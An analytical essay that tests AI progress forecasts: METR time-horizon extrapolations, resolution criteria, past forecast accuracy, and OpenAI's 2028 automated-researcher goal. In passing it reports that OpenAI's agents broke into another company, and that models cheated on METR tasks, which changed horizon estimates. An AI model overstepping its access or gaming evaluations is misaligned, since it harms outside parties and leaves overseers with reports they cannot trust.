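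Guerzhoy shows that something must be wrong with the proof by replacing human behaviour in it with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would also show that learning to classify those photographs is intractable, yet neural networks learned to do it in 2012. The proof would even rule out learning to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

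A repaired proof would have to find examples of human behaviour that are hard to learn and that matter. People with pen and paper can follow almost any procedure, so perhaps some of what they do is as hard to learn as a cipher. Guerzhoy replies that people usually write down the intermediate steps, and examples that include those steps may be much easier to learn from. Removing the steps or hiding the cipher's key may make learning impossible, but for an uninteresting reason. The proof would also have to deal with *inductive biases*, the built-in tendencies that make a learning method good at some kinds of pattern. For example, the networks that first succeeded on ImageNet had a design that suits images.

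This objection seems to refute the proof, though, as Guerzhoy says, it doesn't show that human-like AI is feasible to learn. In a later paper, he makes a bolder argument from evolution: if no physical process could feasibly produce beings that use language, then either our existence is an astronomically unlikely accident, or P equals NP and the supposedly hard problems are easy. But his earlier objection suggests a third possibility, that the problem could be hard in general and easy in the case that arose on Earth. Evolution also didn't learn from samples of human behaviour, so its success wouldn't refute a theorem about learning from them.

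The theorem is about behaving like a person, so even a sound version would have little bearing on most capability claims. A Waymo has fewer injury crashes than human drivers partly because it doesn't drive like them. Van Rooij and colleagues also make their conclusion hard to test when they say that anyone who finds an AI very human-like isn't testing it critically enough. They could fix this by naming a test in advance and the result that would count against them. They are still right to criticize the word "inevitable", because the existence of brains is not nearly enough to show that AGI is bound to arrive.

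### Extending a trend

Projections at least come with dates. The most popular ones extend METR's time horizons, the human working time of tasks that an AI completes half the time. In spring 2026, METR put the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. A working month is about 167 hours. If horizons keep doubling at a steady rate, the time to get from one to the other is:

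days = doubling time × log₂(167 / 16) = doubling time × 3.4

METR has published several doubling times. The trend since 2024 gives 89 days, the trend since 2023 gives 131 days, and a longer series gives 207 days. The starting point is also uncertain, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The table shows how long the wait would be in each case:

| Horizon at the start | Doublings needed | At 89 days each | At 131 days each | At 207 days each |
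|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 hours | 4.3 | 380 days | 560 days | 890 days |
| 16 hours | 3.4 | 300 days | 440 days | 700 days |
| 55 hours | 1.6 | 140 days | 210 days | 330 days |

Counting from spring 2026, the dates in the middle row run from early 2027 to early 2028, and those in the whole table run from late summer 2026 to autumn 2028. Quoting a single month from this table involves a choice that readers should know about. Anyone with a newer estimate can put it into the formula. Such estimates should be more reliable because METR added longer tasks to its test set in November 2026.

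The right doubling time to use depends on what is driving progress. If progress sped up in 2024 because of a new training method that can keep improving, 89 days is the better guide, but if that method gave a one-time boost, the slower long-run rate may return. If the latest horizon estimate is too high, the doubling time that METR fits to recent models is probably too short as well, and both errors will make a forecast that uses these numbers too early.

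A model with a month-long (167-hour) 50 percent horizon would still fail about half the time on tasks of that length. Claude Opus 4.5's 80 percent horizon was about eleven times shorter than its 50 percent horizon. If that ratio held, the model with the month-long horizon would have an 80 percent horizon of about 16 hours, or two working days. Raising the 80 percent horizon to a month would take another 3.4 doublings, which would roughly double every wait in the middle row, to about 600, 890 and 1,410 days.

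The tasks also leave out parts of an employee's job, such as deciding what to do, remembering what a colleague said months earlier, and noticing that the instructions are wrong. Most tasks come with clear instructions and a program that scores the result. So the claim "AI will do a month of software work by 2027" should at least include the qualifiers "half the time" and "on well-specified tasks".

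### How to make a projection checkable

"AI will soon do a month's work" can't be wrong, because nobody has said what soon or work means. Forecasters deal with this by writing *resolution criteria*, the rules for deciding whether a forecast came true, before they know the outcome. The criteria specify the event, the deadline, the source of the result and the person who decides unclear cases. For the horizon, they might read:

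"This question resolves yes if METR publishes, by 31 December 2027, a 50 percent time horizon of at least 167 hours for any model, with cheating counted as failure. If METR stops publishing horizons or says it can't measure ones this long, the question is void."

The clause about cheating is needed because METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was well above 167 hours or far below it, depending on how METR counted cheating. Without the clause, one side could have claimed in June 2026 that the goal had been met, and the other that it was still far off. The rule for a void question matters because a test can stop giving useful measurements before the deadline, as METR's earlier task set did when models became too good for it.

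A forecast also needs a probability. Forecasters often score probabilities with the *Brier score*, which is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, so the method rewards people for expressing the right amount of doubt. Someone who says 80 percent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. If eight of ten such events happen, their average is 0.16. Someone who said 100 percent every time would average 0.20, and someone who said 50 percent every time would average 0.25.

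Good criteria can still measure the wrong thing. Metaculus, a forecasting website, has a question about when the first "weakly general AI" will appear. To count, a single system has to pass a demanding Turing test, answer questions that depend on resolving ambiguous pronouns, do well on a school mathematics exam, and learn an old video game, *Montezuma's Revenge*, from limited play. A system could do most economically valuable work before anyone tested it on that game. The forecast date is therefore partly a prediction about what people will test, and it may be a poor guide to when AI will become useful.

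### How past forecasts turned out

Forecasts about AI have been wrong in both directions. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, described superintelligence arriving by the end of 2027. Graders who compared its early predictions with events found that progress was about 65 percent as fast as predicted, and a later grading raised this to about 75 percent. If the whole scenario ran at those speeds, events it placed in December 2027 would happen around May 2029 or November 2028, respectively.

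That calculation assumes that a late scenario stays late by the same proportion. *AI 2027* predicts that AI will speed up AI research, so progress could speed up sharply if that prediction is right, or fall further behind the scenario if it's wrong. Even if the early predictions hold, they give only modest support to the later ones, because benchmark scores and revenue can grow on schedule without leading to superintelligence.

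Other forecasters have been too cautious. Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute predicted a best score of 14 percent on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, but AI systems scored higher. Yet Metaculus forecasters have moved their date for weakly general AI later, so they had been expecting it too soon.

These records can be consistent with each other. Companies can aim their training at a benchmark with a clear score, while a milestone that combines several abilities is reached only when the slowest one develops. That would lead people to underestimate benchmark scores and expect broad milestones too early. But three cases are far too few to establish such a rule, and each comes from a forecast that people happened to remember. A fair comparison would score every forecast that a group made on a given date.

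Anyone who has to act on a projection should prepare for a range of dates. A company that plans for month-long horizons in mid-2027 should also know what it would do if they came six months earlier or two years later.

### OpenAI's automated researcher by March 2028

A company roadmap is harder to judge than an ordinary forecast because the company can influence the outcome. It can spend more to meet the date, decide to slow down, or redefine the goal. OpenAI has already done some of each with its plan for an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

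The goal has had several wordings:

- In October 2025, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, described a fully autonomous AI researcher that can run independent research projects, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028*.
- In June 2026, Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, wrote that AI systems working alongside OpenAI's researchers may be doing "a significant fraction" of its research by March 2028.
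- In September 2026, OpenAI described a researcher that "can work under human supervision".

In September, Fortune still described the goal as a system that could set its own research questions. An AI that needs a person to choose its projects would fail under the first wording but could pass under the other two. "A significant fraction" might mean 20 percent or 80 percent, and it might refer to hours, code or ideas.

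OpenAI's agents broke into another company in July 2026, so promising to supervise them is sensible, and the change isn't necessarily an attempt to lower the bar. A system might be able to work alone even if its owner chooses to supervise it, but anyone who claims that it can should say whether it needs the supervision. A log of interventions would show whether people only approved an experiment's budget or also told the agent that its idea wouldn't work.

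MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* quotes Altman as saying "We may totally fail at this goal". TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* reports that he gave the date when asked when AGI would arrive. He called AGI an overloaded term, but many people will still read the date as a forecast of AGI. The June wording describes much less than AGI, since AI could do a large share of one company's research and still be unable to do most jobs.

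### Who would decide, and how

At present OpenAI would be the judge. It declared the research intern finished "according to our measurements", in a post that also supplied the definition. If the same thing happens in March 2028, outsiders will learn that OpenAI is satisfied. Criteria like these, fixed now, would tell them more:

| Item | A possible criterion |
|---|---|
| System | One named version and its harness, in existence by 31 March 2028 |
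| Task | Twenty research projects, each worth about three months of a skilled researcher's time |
| Choice of question | Outsiders name a field, and the system chooses the question |
| Human help | Approval of safety and spending only, with any research advice counted as a failure |
| Comparison | Human researchers with the same field and computing budget |
| Success | Expert reviewers, who don't know which paper is which, rate the system's paper at least as good in 10 of the 20 pairs |
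| Judge | Reviewers paid by neither OpenAI nor its rivals |
| No test | The goal counts as unverified, not as met or missed |

With twenty pairs, luck would play a limited part. A system whose papers would match or beat the human ones 30 percent of the time in the long run would pass the test about 5 percent of the time, while one that would do so 60 percent of the time would pass about 87 percent of the time. The test would be expensive, but by mid-August 2026 the median researcher at OpenAI was already using more than $600 of computing a day on agents, at the prices customers pay, and the top tenth were using more than $7,000.

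Those sums are good evidence that the agents are useful to the researchers, but only weak evidence that the agents can replace them. OpenAI divides research into six phases, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. Use has grown in every phase, but high-level planning, which an independent researcher would need most, still makes up a minimal fraction of what the agents write. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, though OpenAI notes that its supply of computing has also grown, so the agents can't be credited with the whole increase.

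OpenAI uses an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded, and its success rates exclude sessions with an uncertain outcome. That is reasonable for fixing a bug, but in research it's often unclear for months whether an idea was any good. The tasks that best distinguish a researcher from an assistant are therefore probably the most likely to be excluded.

The success rates that OpenAI does report generally rose for tasks of several lengths between January and July 2026. But finishing every eight-hour task still wouldn't be the same as running a project for three months. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind such measures, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more and more of people's time.

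Outside evidence is more limited and less favourable. The shadow evaluation by Kirgis and colleagues came closest to the test proposed here, and the graders rejected both of the agents' papers. Those agents used models from before Astra, so the finding may be out of date. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result shows how much 10,000 newer agents can do on one problem, but OpenAI's mathematicians directed them.

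This evidence makes the June 2026 goal look achievable, especially if "a significant fraction" means a share of the working hours. It gives little support to the October 2025 version. No published result shows an AI system choosing a worthwhile research question and completing the project alone.

OpenAI could also miss the date for reasons unrelated to what its technology can do. It says it will slow or stop development if it can't make its systems safe enough, and in August 2026 it restricted work on Astra. In the following week, the computing power assigned to certain training experiments with Astra-class models fell by 59 percent, although other models took up about 85 percent of the freed capacity. If OpenAI has no automated researcher in March 2028, its projection will have failed, but a critic would need to know whether OpenAI had been working at full speed before concluding that the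 technology had failed too.
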